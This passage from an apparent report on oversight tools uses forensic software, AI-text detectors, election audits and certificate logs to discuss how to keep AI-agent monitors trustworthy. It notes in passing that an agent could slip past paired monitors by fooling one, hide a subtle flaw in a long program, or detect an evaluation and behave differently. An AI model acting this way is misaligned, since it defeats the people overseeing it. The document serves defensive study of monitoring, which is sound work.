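Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells software that police use to copy the contents of a phone and produce a report for investigators and courts. In December 2020 it announced that it could extract messages from Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, responded on 21 April 2021 with a blog post about flaws in Cellebrite's products.

Marlinspike had found components in the software that nobody had updated for years. A specially made file on a phone could take control of the computer used to examine the phone. According to the post, the file could then alter the report about that phone, as well as earlier and later reports on the same computer, without leaving a trace in their timestamps or checksums. A video demonstrated the attack, but only by displaying a harmless message.

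The flaw was potentially far-reaching because forensic evidence depends on the assumption that copying a phone does not change the record of what was on it. If one phone could corrupt reports about others, a defendant could question evidence from a phone that had nothing unusual on it.

Signal had a much less neutral motive than Horshack, because it had a direct interest in making police and courts doubt a product that could read its users' messages. Marlinspike offered to give Cellebrite the details only if Cellebrite disclosed the flaws it used to get into phones. The post also hinted, in a joking tone, that future versions of Signal would place unexplained files on some users' devices. Even if the files did nothing, the hint gave defence lawyers a reason to question evidence from any phone with Signal installed. Of the four cases, this one looks most like a discrediting attack, but the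 technical claim behind it was sound enough for Cellebrite to act on.

Cellebrite issued an update within about a week and limited which of its products could perform one type of iPhone extraction. It told customers that it had found no case of anyone exploiting the flaw in real use. It did not make a point of publicly disputing Marlinspike's motives. Outsiders could not verify that the update solved the problem, because Signal had not published enough detail for them to test it.

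A defence lawyer in Maryland, Ramon Rozas, quickly asked for a new trial in a case that had relied partly on Cellebrite's software. But no published ruling appears to have thrown out phone evidence because of Signal's post. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar then at Stanford University, had predicted in May 2021 that judges would want some sign of tampering with the evidence in the case before them, and that the possibility alone would rarely be enough. American courts usually let a jury hear about weaknesses in evidence and decide how much it is worth, unless the doubt is severe.

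Investigators can often check a disputed report. If the police still have the phone, they can examine it again with an updated program or another company's product and compare its messages with those on the other person's phone.

Police forces kept using Cellebrite. Its revenue rose from about $195 million in 2020 to $246 million in 2021 and about $401 million in 2024. Those figures cover all its products and don't measure customers' private doubts, but they rule out a collapse in demand. Most police forces have no other way to read large numbers of phones, so they had a strong reason to accept the repair.

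### Universities and AI-text detectors

Some universities switched off detectors of AI-written text because of ordinary errors, with no attacker involved. These programs usually estimate from a passage's wording how likely it is that a language model wrote it, and they don't rely on a watermark.

Early detectors of AI-written text were often poor. One that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught only 26% of AI-written texts in the company's own tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If one essay in ten came from an AI, about three-quarters of the essays it flagged would have been written by humans. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

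AI-text detectors also wrongly flagged non-native English speakers more often. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, compared with about 5% of essays by American schoolchildren. Simpler vocabulary makes text more predictable, and the detectors treated predictable text as a sign of AI. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, even though AI had now edited the text.

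Turnitin's AI detector, the one most universities had to decide about, was not among those seven. Turnitin added it to its widely used plagiarism checker in April 2023. The company said the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human-written documents, and accepted that it would miss about 15% of AI-written text to keep false accusations rare. It later found that low scores were less reliable and began marking results below 20% with a warning.

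Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so even a 1% false positive rate could have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. The university also objected that Turnitin did not explain how the detector reached its results, and raised concerns about student privacy and bias against non-native speakers.

Vanderbilt's arithmetic is sound, but it leaves out the correct flags. If an AI wrote a tenth of those 75,000 papers, a detector with Turnitin's stated error rates would correctly flag 6,375 and wrongly flag 675, so about 90% of its alarms would be correct. The hypothetical AI monitor in the earlier cost example was worth running at a precision of 8%, because a false alarm cost the company only $10 of a reviewer's time. A student falsely accused of cheating can lose a degree. The number of false positives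 an institution can tolerate depends on what it does with an alarm and whether anyone can check it. A lecturer who receives an AI score usually has no original text to compare the essay with.

Two Australian universities later stopped using Turnitin's AI detector too. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, most of them involving AI, and dismissed about a quarter of the referrals after investigating. It dropped the detector in March 2025 because it had found the tool ineffective. Curtin University switched the detector off from 1 January 2026 but kept Turnitin's plagiarism checker. This was a careful distinction, because a plagiarism match gives lecturers a source they can check, unlike an AI score.

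Better detectors existed by then. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago compared three commercial detectors with an older open-source one, using nearly 2,000 human-written passages and AI-written counterparts. The commercial detectors did much better than the open-source one. The best, made by Pangram, had error rates near zero on medium and long passages, and it still performed well when the researchers used software designed to disguise AI text. If a detector wrongly flagged one human paper in 1,000, Vanderbilt would face about 70 false accusations a year instead of 675.

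Those results weaken the argument universities relied on in 2023, that detectors were too inaccurate. They do not show how a detector performs on every kind of student writing, or on essays that a student wrote and an AI then polished, for which the right answer is unclear. Students also still cannot inspect the reasoning behind a score. Universities that dropped their detectors over false positives should look at the newer evidence, but those that objected to unexplained accusations have less reason to change their minds.

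Many universities kept their detectors throughout, often with a rule that a score alone could not prove misconduct. Those that dropped them turned to supervised exams and asked students to share drafts or discuss their work. These methods take more staff time, but they predate AI detection, so universities could return to them without waiting for a new product.

### What separates repair from abandonment

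| | Nikon | Apple | Cellebrite | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who exposed the flaw | A photographer trying out a new feature | Anonymous programmers, then academics | The maker of an app that the tool could read | Researchers and the universities themselves |
| How far it reached | One mode of one camera, and checkers that ignore revocation | One of several safeguards | Potentially all reports on an affected computer | Any paper, with more errors for some writers |
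| What the institution did | Suspended the service and revoked all certificates | Postponed the plan, then dropped it | Issued an update within about a week | Some dropped the detector, others kept it |
| What took the tool's place | Nothing from Nikon by August 2026 | Warnings for children about nude images | The repaired tool | Exams, drafts and conversations |

The severity of the flaw does not explain whether a tool stayed in use. Signal described the most alarming flaw, which let a single phone corrupt evidence about other people in Cellebrite's software, yet that software stayed in use. Apple abandoned its scanning plan even though the hash collisions found in its system had to get past several further safeguards before they could hurt anyone.

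A better explanation for the different outcomes is whether a repair would have answered the main objection. Cellebrite's critics in court questioned whether its reports were accurate, and an update could deal with that. Even with a better hash, Apple would still have had to decide what to do if a government demanded a search for political material. The universities' case falls in between, because newer detectors answer the complaint about errors but not the one about unexplained accusations.

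It also mattered how much users depended on the tool. Police forces would have lost evidence they use every day by giving up the tool. Nikon's service was a week old and still in beta, Apple's had not started, and universities could go back to older ways of assessing students. An AI company that can't safely run its agents without a monitor is more like the police. If customers or staff already resent the monitor for reading private conversations, the company is more like Apple, because they can use a flaw to demand the monitor's removal and a repair will not satisfy them.

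Nikon's case doesn't clearly fit either outcome. The flaw seems fixable, since PetaPixel suggested two fixes on the day it reported the flaw, including refusing to sign multiple exposures at all. Yet the service was still off a year later. A suspension with no end date can turn into abandonment without anyone deciding on it, which is one reason to set an end date in advance.

These explanations fit the four cases partly because they are based on them, and other differences could matter just as much. For example, Cellebrite sells its tool and would have lost income, whereas Apple was offering the scanning for free.

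Four cases cannot show how often an exposed flaw leads to abandonment. If Apple and the universities count as abandonment and the other two do not, the rate is two in four. Even if these cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 7% and 93%. They are far from random, because all four attracted publicity. A company that quietly repairs its monitor after a private report attracts none, so famous cases probably overstate how often institutions give up. The count also treats many universities as one case, although some of them kept their detectors, and it could change depending on what Nikon eventually does.

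## Checks that hold even when the tool is compromised

When Cellebrite issued an update after Signal's post, outsiders could not tell whether it solved the problem. Some systems avoid this by producing evidence that people can check without trusting the tool. With such evidence, an institution can admit a flaw and still show that the tool's results were right, or find out which ones were wrong. Election officials and browser makers have the most experience with this approach, and parts of it would also work for AI monitors.

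### Software independence

Rivest and Wack (2006) named the underlying idea in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, a draft about US voting machines. A voting system is software independent if an unnoticed fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

If a touch-screen voting machine stores votes only in its memory, officials have no separate record to check the result against. If somebody alleges that a bug changed the result, officials can examine the program, but they can't realistically prove that a large program has no errors. When a scanner reads paper ballots, people can check its result by counting the same ballots by hand.

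Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, suggests imagining an adversary who can secretly replace all the software. If that adversary could change the winner without risking detection, the election depends on its software. He says to "verify the election results, not the voting system".

Testing voting machines is a weaker safeguard. Officials can cast practice votes on election day, but malicious software might receive a signal that a test is under way and record votes correctly until it ends. An AI evaluation has the same weakness if the model detects the test.

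Rivest also distinguishes detecting an error from correcting it. Officials can correct a wrong result by recounting paper ballots. If a system reveals an error but keeps no usable record of the votes, the officials' only remedy is a new election. Someone could discredit an election run on such a system by corrupting the software and making sure officials notice.

### Confirming a result with 150 ballots

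Counting every ballot by hand takes a long time. A risk-limiting audit checks randomly drawn paper ballots instead, and caps the chance of confirming a wrong outcome. The simplest kind, a ballot-polling audit, needs nothing from the machines except the reported result. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) gives a version that observers can follow with pencil and paper.

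Suppose the machines report a 60% to 40% result and officials choose a 5% risk limit. The auditors start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by 1.2, which is the reported 60% divided by the 50% expected in a tie. Each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.8, or 40% divided by 50%. The auditors confirm the result when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit.

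The score works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1. If the election was really a tie, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the game is fair and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the reported winner actually lost, the gambler's odds are even worse. A wrong result therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing the audit.

If the report is right, the score typically grows by about 2% per ballot and takes roughly 150 ballots to reach 20. It would also reach 20 if the first 17 ballots were all for the winner. If the score stays low, the auditors keep drawing ballots until they have counted every one, if necessary, and the full count then replaces the machines' result.

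The number of ballots an audit must examine depends mostly on how close the race was and hardly at all on turnout. With a 10% risk limit and a slightly different rule that makes a needless full count unlikely, Lindeman and Stark expect an audit to examine 120 ballots if the winner has 60% of the vote, 480 at 55% and 3,860 at 52%. An audit of about 97 ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California, where voters cast 13.7 million. In *BRAVO*, Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012) calculated the expected sample size for 255 state presidential contests and found a median of 307 ballots.

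A comparison audit needs fewer ballots than a ballot-polling audit but more data. The machines have to record how they read each ballot, and the auditors check those readings against the paper. In one of Lindeman and Stark's examples, the winner has 4,000 votes and the runner-up 3,500, out of 10,000 ballots. At a 10% risk limit, the auditors can stop after 96 ballots if every reading was correct. A ballot-polling audit of the same contest would take about 1,400 on average. But each ballot that the machine counted for the winner but the voter had marked for a loser adds 140 ballots to the comparison audit.

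Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026. Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public to select the ballots, so nobody who had tampered with the count could have known which ballots would be checked (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). The audited contests included a Senate race that the Democrat won by 12 points. At a 5% risk limit, the ballot-polling method above would need only about 420 ballots for that margin.

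The podcaster Joe Oltmann objected that "a dice roll is not an audit", which confuses how officials choose the ballots with how they check them. Lara Logan, a former CBS correspondent, wanted a full count and an investigation into whether voters were eligible. An audit of the count cannot show whether voters were eligible, so officials should not present it as if it could. Whether audits raise public confidence is also a separate matter from whether they catch errors.

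Every such audit depends on trustworthy paper ballots. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) defines a correct result as the one a full hand count of the ballots would show, so the audit cannot detect whether somebody added, removed or altered ballots beforehand. Lindeman and Stark warn that the audit "might be mere theater" unless officials first show that they kept the ballots safe and can account for all of them.

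A paper ballot may also be wrong from the start if it was printed by a machine on which the voter chose candidates by touch screen. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (Wallach, 2019) discusses the worry that malicious software could print the wrong choices, that voters might not notice, and that those who did would have no real proof. Cryptographic voting systems avoid relying on stored paper by letting voters check electronically that their votes were recorded correctly. But every chain of evidence requires some assumptions, as *End-to-end verifiability* (2015) points out. One advantage of paper ballots is that ordinary observers can watch people guard and count them.

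### The DigiNotar breach

Websites use certificates much as Nikon's cameras did. Organisations called certificate authorities issue them to vouch for a site's identity, and each browser has a list of the authorities it accepts. Anyone who has a false certificate for a bank and can intercept a customer's traffic can pose as the bank.

In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created a false certificate for Google. According to *Black Tulip*, the final report of the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. It had missed the Google certificate, which somebody used to intercept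 the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

DigiNotar kept the breach secret for weeks. It admitted the problem only after someone in Iran saw a warning while logging in to Gmail and wrote about it on a forum, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011).

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. The intruder had taken control of all eight servers that managed the issuing of certificates, and had deleted or changed records on them. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on those servers, so the absence of suspicious entries did not prove that there were no other false certificates. The intruder could also have made certificates that browsers could not distinguish from genuine ones. Nobody could therefore rely on any certificate from the affected systems, even though most of the certificates were presumably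 genuine.

Google, Microsoft and Mozilla moved to reject all of DigiNotar's certificates, IEEE Spectrum reported in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. DigiNotar went bankrupt, according to De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)*. Nikon later had to revoke every certificate it had issued for its cameras.

The intruder apparently wanted to spy on Iranians, which required browsers to keep trusting DigiNotar. The attack was subversion, but its discovery destroyed the company's credibility.

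Web encryption survived because it did not depend on DigiNotar alone. Browser makers could remove the company from their lists of trusted authorities, and its customers could get certificates from others on those lists. The change was hard on the Dutch government, which used DigiNotar for its online services, but most websites did not have to do anything.

Having many certificate authorities also created a risk, because any of them could vouch for any website. A breach at the least careful one endangered users of sites that had never bought a certificate from it. Browser makers could limit the damage once a breach became known, but they needed a way to learn of breaches quickly.

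### How public logs expose false certificates

The breach helped motivate Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs described in Laurie, Langley and Kasper's *Certificate Transparency* (2013). Before an authority issues a certificate, it normally sends the contents to one or more logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to publish the entry within a fixed time. The website presents the timestamps with its certificate, and browsers refuse a certificate that lacks them. Chrome applies this rule to all certificates issued after April 2018, and Firefox has since adopted a similar one, according to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*.

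The owner of a website can search the logs for certificates that name the site and report any they did not request. Browsers reject certificates that are not logged, so an attacker cannot use a false one without logging it where the owner can see it. The intruder at DigiNotar issued the first false certificate seven weeks before the public learned of the attack. If browsers had required public logging then, Google could have found the false certificate in its name much sooner.

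Nobody has to trust the organisations that run the logs, because each log is a Merkle tree. The log computes a hash of every entry, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. The log signs each new root and can prove that the latest version still contains everything in an earlier one. For a log with a billion certificates, that proof needs at most 31 hashes. If a log shows different versions to different people, they can find out by comparing roots.

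The logs don't prevent false certificates, and they help only if somebody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the internet company that runs a service at that address. Millions of devices use the service to look up websites. Cloudflare admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it missed the certificates for a year and a half, although they were in the public logs and it runs a monitoring service for such mistakes.

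Cloudflare's system did not raise alerts for certificates issued for IP addresses. The company had also left alerts off for some of its domains because it issued so many certificates that the alerts were too noisy to review. Outsiders noticed the problem in September 2025, but Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent through its vulnerability programme. They began to investigate after Zhang described the certificates on a public mailing list (*Incident Report*, 2025).

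Fina said it had created the certificates by mistake during internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. The discovery was partly luck, because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs. Browsers require logging, but most of the software that looks up websites does not, so that software might still have accepted them.

An AI company could keep its monitor's records in a similar log. At a minimum, it should store them where neither the agents nor the monitor can change them, which would avoid DigiNotar's mistake. It could also publish a new root every day without revealing the records. An independent auditor could then compare the company's full records with the published roots and check whether they contain a disputed entry. A match would show that nobody had altered the records since the roots were published, but not that the monitor had recorded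 everything.

### Random review of cleared actions

A company normally reviews only the actions its monitor flags. To check the ones the monitor clears, it can have people review a random sample of them. The reviewers need the original record of what the agent did, not the monitor's summary. Something outside the monitor's control has to choose the sample, because a compromised monitor could send reviewers only harmless cases.

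Suppose reviewers examine 3,000 cleared actions and find nothing harmful. If 0.1% of all cleared actions were harmful, the chance of drawing 3,000 harmless ones would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the harmful share is therefore about 0.1%. For any large sample with no harmful cases, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* uses a slightly stricter convention, under which 2,000 results without an error give a bound of 0.18% instead of 0.15%.

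A company can answer a sweeping accusation against its monitor by reviewing a small random sample of the actions the monitor cleared. If a critic says that 1% of those actions are harmful, about 300 random reviews that find no harmful actions are enough to reject the claim with 95% confidence. The company doesn't have to show that the monitor has no flaws or explain how it works.

The method is much less useful when harm is very rare. In the earlier cost example, with 100,000 actions a day, only about one cleared action in 100,000 was harmful, a hundredth of the upper bound that 3,000 clean reviews can establish. Switching the monitor off would make the harmful share ten times as high, but a sample of 3,000 would still contain no harmful action 74% of the time, compared with 97% with the monitor on. A clean sample is therefore only weak evidence that the monitor has any effect.

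| Harmful share to rule out | Clean reviews needed | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | $3 million |

The last row equals three full days of everything the agents do. A company can reduce the work by concentrating on dangerous actions. If only 1,000 actions a day touch systems where serious harm is possible, people could review all of them for $10,000 a day, which is worthwhile if a single miss would be very expensive. But the company would have to identify those actions correctly without relying on the monitor.

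The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise harm when they see it. If they recognise half of the harmful actions, 3,000 clean reviews give an upper bound of 0.2%. If they recognise a tenth, the bound rises to 1%, and if they recognise none, no number of reviews is enough. Reviewers could easily miss all of the harm when an agent hides a subtle flaw in a long program, just as voters may overlook a wrong name on a printed ballot.

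A company can estimate how much its reviewers miss by planting known harmful actions among the ones they check. The estimate covers only the kinds of harm the test's designers thought to plant, so it may understate what reviewers miss when an agent is better at hiding flaws than the designers are. The bound also counts harmful actions without weighing their severity, so even a very small harmful share could include one action that causes a disaster.

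### Asking for a second detector

Another check is to act only when independent tools agree. *Abductive Corroboration* tested this with 200 AI-generated images, 200 real photographs and five detectors, one of which looked for OpenAI's watermark.

| Detectors that had to flag an image | AI images caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 98% | 28% |
| At least two | 91.5% | 2% |
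| At least three | 69% | 0% |

Requiring a second detector to agree removed most false positives and lost few correct results. If one image in 100 were AI-generated, this requirement would raise precision from about 3% to 32%. However, the test included only 200 real photographs, so the zero in the last row is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 1.83%.

The improvement over the best single detector was smaller. A commercial detector from Hive caught 84% of the AI images on its own and flagged none of the photographs. A stricter threshold on one detector would also reduce false positives, but the paper leaves a comparison with that simpler method to future work.

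Agreement between detectors is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. In a larger test with 2,000 real photographs, two open-source detectors wrongly flagged 336 and 110 of them. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have had about 18 in common, but they had at least 32. Both use the same underlying image model, SigLIP2, which may explain part of the overlap. Some photographs may also look artificial to almost any detector.

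The test did not include an attacker, who could look for a weakness that the detectors share. The pictures that Shi and colleagues designed to trigger one guard rarely triggered another, which is encouraging. But a company that buys two monitors from different suppliers may not know that both use the same language model. Rivest had similar doubts about running voting systems from several manufacturers side by side, because separate products would be hard to arrange and the result would still depend on software.

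Requiring monitors to agree also makes subversion easier. If two monitors each catch 90% of harmful actions and their errors are unrelated, at least one of them flags 99%, but both flag only 81%. When both must agree, an agent can avoid an alarm by fooling just one. If a company instead acts on any single alarm, an attacker can cause false positives by triggering either monitor. One compromise is to send an action to a reviewer after a single alarm, but require two before the system blocks anything automatically.

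The company should also plan for losing one of its monitors. If it has two and raises an alarm only when both agree, dropping one leaves it with no alarms until it changes the rule. With three monitors and a rule that any two must agree, it can drop one and keep using the others, much as browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar and kept relying on other certificate authorities.

A tool that points to a source text, such as a plagiarism checker or the watermark design by Lin, Shahabi and Song, lets people examine that text themselves, whereas a second detector only provides another assessment.

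## How institutions can respond to a known compromise

A company with independent records and random reviews can find out whether a reported flaw is real. It still has to decide what to do in the meantime, and how much to switch off once it knows.

### From the first report to restored service

If a critic publishes a way to make a company's monitor approve harmful actions, the company should try to reproduce the flaw on a copy while leaving the real monitor running. One named person should have the authority to act on the result and a deadline for doing so.

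If the flaw is real, the company has to find out which kinds of action it affects, when it first appeared and whether anyone has used it. To answer the last question, the company has to search its records of actions that the monitor cleared. DigiNotar could not search its own records reliably, because the intruder had been able to change the logs.

In the earlier cost example, the monitor checked 100,000 actions a day and gained the company $3,410. Suppose the flaw affects only the 2,000 actions a day that change configuration files, and the monitor now catches none of the harmful ones. The publicity attracts attackers, so five of those actions are harmful, and each does $500 of damage.

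| Response during the repair | Daily result, compared with having no monitor |
|---|---|
| Switch the whole monitor off | $0 |
| Keep it on and accept the gap | About $3,340 gained |
| Keep it on and have people review all 2,000 affected actions | About $14,160 lost |
| Keep it on and stop agents from changing configuration files | About $5,840 gained, minus the value of the lost work |

Stopping the agents is the best choice if the average blocked action is worth less than $1.25 to the company. Human review is far too expensive here, but if each harmful action cost $50,000, review would prevent $250,000 of harm a day for $20,000.

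When an oversight tool fails, it is often better to suspend the activity that relied on it than to suspend the tool itself. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their model training after their AI systems misbehaved. Suspending the activity does not help an attacker who wants AI agents to run unmonitored, but it does help a competitor who wants to disrupt the company's work, which is a reason to restrict as little as possible.

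Suspensions can also frighten people. In March 2021 more than a dozen European countries paused AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine while regulators examined reports of blood clots. The European Medicines Agency concluded within days that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most of the countries resumed using it. YouGov polls that month found majorities in Germany, France and Spain considered the vaccine unsafe. The reports of clots would have worried people even without a pause, so the polls do not isolate the effect of the pause.

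Someone who did not write the fix should test the repaired monitor against the published attack, variations on that attack and the monitor's old test cases, since a fix can break something else. The company can then run the monitor alongside the temporary restriction for a few days before lifting the restriction. If the repair is late, a senior manager should have to choose between extending the suspension and replacing the tool, so that the suspension does not drag on as Nikon's did.

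The last step is to publish what happened, so that an attacker who later announces the compromise reveals nothing new. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did this in August for two of its security incidents. In March, attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, METR saw attackers probing its systems, including a failed attempt to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

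### Rules published before anything goes wrong

A company that has never published its monitor's error rate is vulnerable to anyone who can show a single miss. If it has already said that the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions in tests, one miss reveals nothing new. Suppose an auditor then draws 100 harmful actions at random from a large test set, and the monitor misses 12. A monitor with a true miss rate of 10% would miss 12 or more about three times in ten, so the result is consistent with the published rate.

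The company can also say in advance what would make it suspend the monitor, for example 20 or more misses in such a test.

| True share of harmful actions missed | Chance that the test leads to suspension |
|---|---|
| 10%, as published | 0.2% |
| 15% | 11% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 30% | 99% |

The rule almost never suspends a sound monitor, but it has a 46% chance of keeping one that misses twice as often as advertised. Lowering the limit to 15 misses would suspend that bad monitor 92% of the time, but would also suspend a sound one 7% of the time. A larger test, with 400 actions and a limit of 60 misses, is better than either. It would suspend the sound monitor about once in 1,000 tests and the bad one more than 99% of the time.

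These figures apply only to randomly chosen test cases. A critic who tries thousands of inputs and publishes the 12 that worked has not measured the miss rate. But attackers can reuse those 12 inputs, so the company needs a separate rule for any flaw that outsiders can exploit at will, however rarely it would occur by accident.

Institutions should avoid rules that an attacker can easily trigger. For example, a rule that suspends the monitor if its precision falls below 2% would let anyone who can cause enough false alarms switch the monitor off.

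People can still disagree about whether a published threshold has been crossed. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Counting misses in a test leaves less to interpret, although people can still dispute which cases the test should include.

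A rule that keeps a tool running while its reliability is in question suits whoever benefits from the tool. Australian ministers kept Robodebt for years after accurate criticism, and a promise not to suspend it without conclusive proof would have given them another excuse to keep it. The people harmed by a tool's errors should therefore be able to ask for it to be tested, and someone outside the team that runs the tool should do the testing.

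### Experiments on keeping people's confidence

Lawyers sometimes reveal a damaging fact about their own side before the opponent can, a tactic known as stealing thunder. Kipling Williams and colleagues tested it in 1993 in mock criminal and civil trials. Some participants heard the damaging fact from the opposing side, some heard it first from the side it hurt, and some never heard it. Early disclosure significantly reduced the damage. In a 2003 follow-up, Williams and two colleagues found that the advantage disappeared when the opposing lawyer told the jurors that the disclosure was a tactic.

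Companies get a similar benefit. Laura Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper found in 2003 that people in the role of journalists rated a company's spokesperson as more credible if the company had been the first to announce its crisis, but were also more interested in the story. A company that discloses a minor flaw in its monitor may therefore be better trusted and more widely criticised.

At least one person who follows AI companies closely has reacted as these studies would lead us to expect. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls some of Anthropic's disclosures alarming but finds the company's report moderately reassuring overall, because Anthropic did not have to reveal its mistakes. That conclusion assumes that Anthropic did not leave out the worst ones.

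Whether to apologise depends on the accusation. Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) showed participants a video of a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored trust better than a denial when the accountant was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when the accusation was deliberate dishonesty. An apology also worked better if later evidence showed that the accountant was guilty, and a denial worked better if it showed that the accountant was innocent.

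A company whose monitor has a real flaw should therefore admit it, and one facing a forged log should deny the accusation and show its records. But the company may have to speak before it knows which is true. Two further studies by the same group, published in 2007, found that refusing to confirm or deny an accusation did about as badly as an apology when the charge was dishonesty, and about as badly as a denial when the charge was incompetence. The studies did not test a statement of what the company is checking and when it will report back, which might do better.

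If a monitor fails repeatedly, a better-worded response is unlikely to save its reputation. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) had 400 people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to improve. None of the four responses fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. Denials did worst, with little difference between the other three.

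Institutions can also prepare people before they hear a false claim. John Carey and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of message in the United States and Brazil. One explained in advance how officials keep elections secure. In the other, politicians who had an apparent reason to dispute the result vouched for it. Both increased confidence in elections. In another US experiment, the advance information worked better without an explicit warning that false claims were coming. The equivalent for an AI company would be to explain how its monitor works and how often it errs, rather than to warn customers about saboteurs.

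In 2024 Jacob Jaffe and colleagues described various election audits to 2,000 Americans and asked how confident each audit would make them. Who carried out the audit and how officials announced the result mattered more than the size of the error it found. Republicans and Democrats largely agreed about which features were reassuring. People could therefore stay confident in a count that a well-presented audit had shown to be inaccurate, or lose confidence in an accurate count because of who audited it.

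Nearly all these participants had only read about or watched what they were judging. A customer who relies on a monitor every day has more reason to examine the evidence, and more to lose if the company's reassurance is wrong.

### Who should judge a disputed flaw

An operator that judges complaints about its own tool has a conflict of interest, as Voatz did. AI developers were long in a similar position with outside assessments of their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. As late as June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the results of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish them (METR, 2026).

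Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened these terms in the autumn. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four organisations has its own scope, so the table uses the terms that Apollo and Transluce have described.

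| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff use internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Selected models, records and evaluations, for four months (Apollo) or six weeks (Transluce) |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto over its findings | Both publish, but Transluce may not report on models that OpenAI only uses internally |
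| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information |
| Openness about redaction | METR can disclose that it happened and whether it affected important findings | Both can explain how it affected their conclusions |

Anthropic's terms, summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), give broader access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees.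 OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships and that embedded assessment has no standards yet.

The limits on conversations matter especially for oversight tools, because asking an employee may be the easiest way to find out whether staff have quietly raised a monitor's alarm threshold. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The ban on reporting about internal models leaves a bigger gap, because a monitor on the company's own agents may be watching those models.

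One clear strength of OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce is its route of appeal. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. If Transluce found that an evaluation did not work, people with authority over the company would see all the evidence even if the public did not.

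A developer with the right to redact a report can remove much of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who might have interpreted it differently have to rely on METR's judgement.

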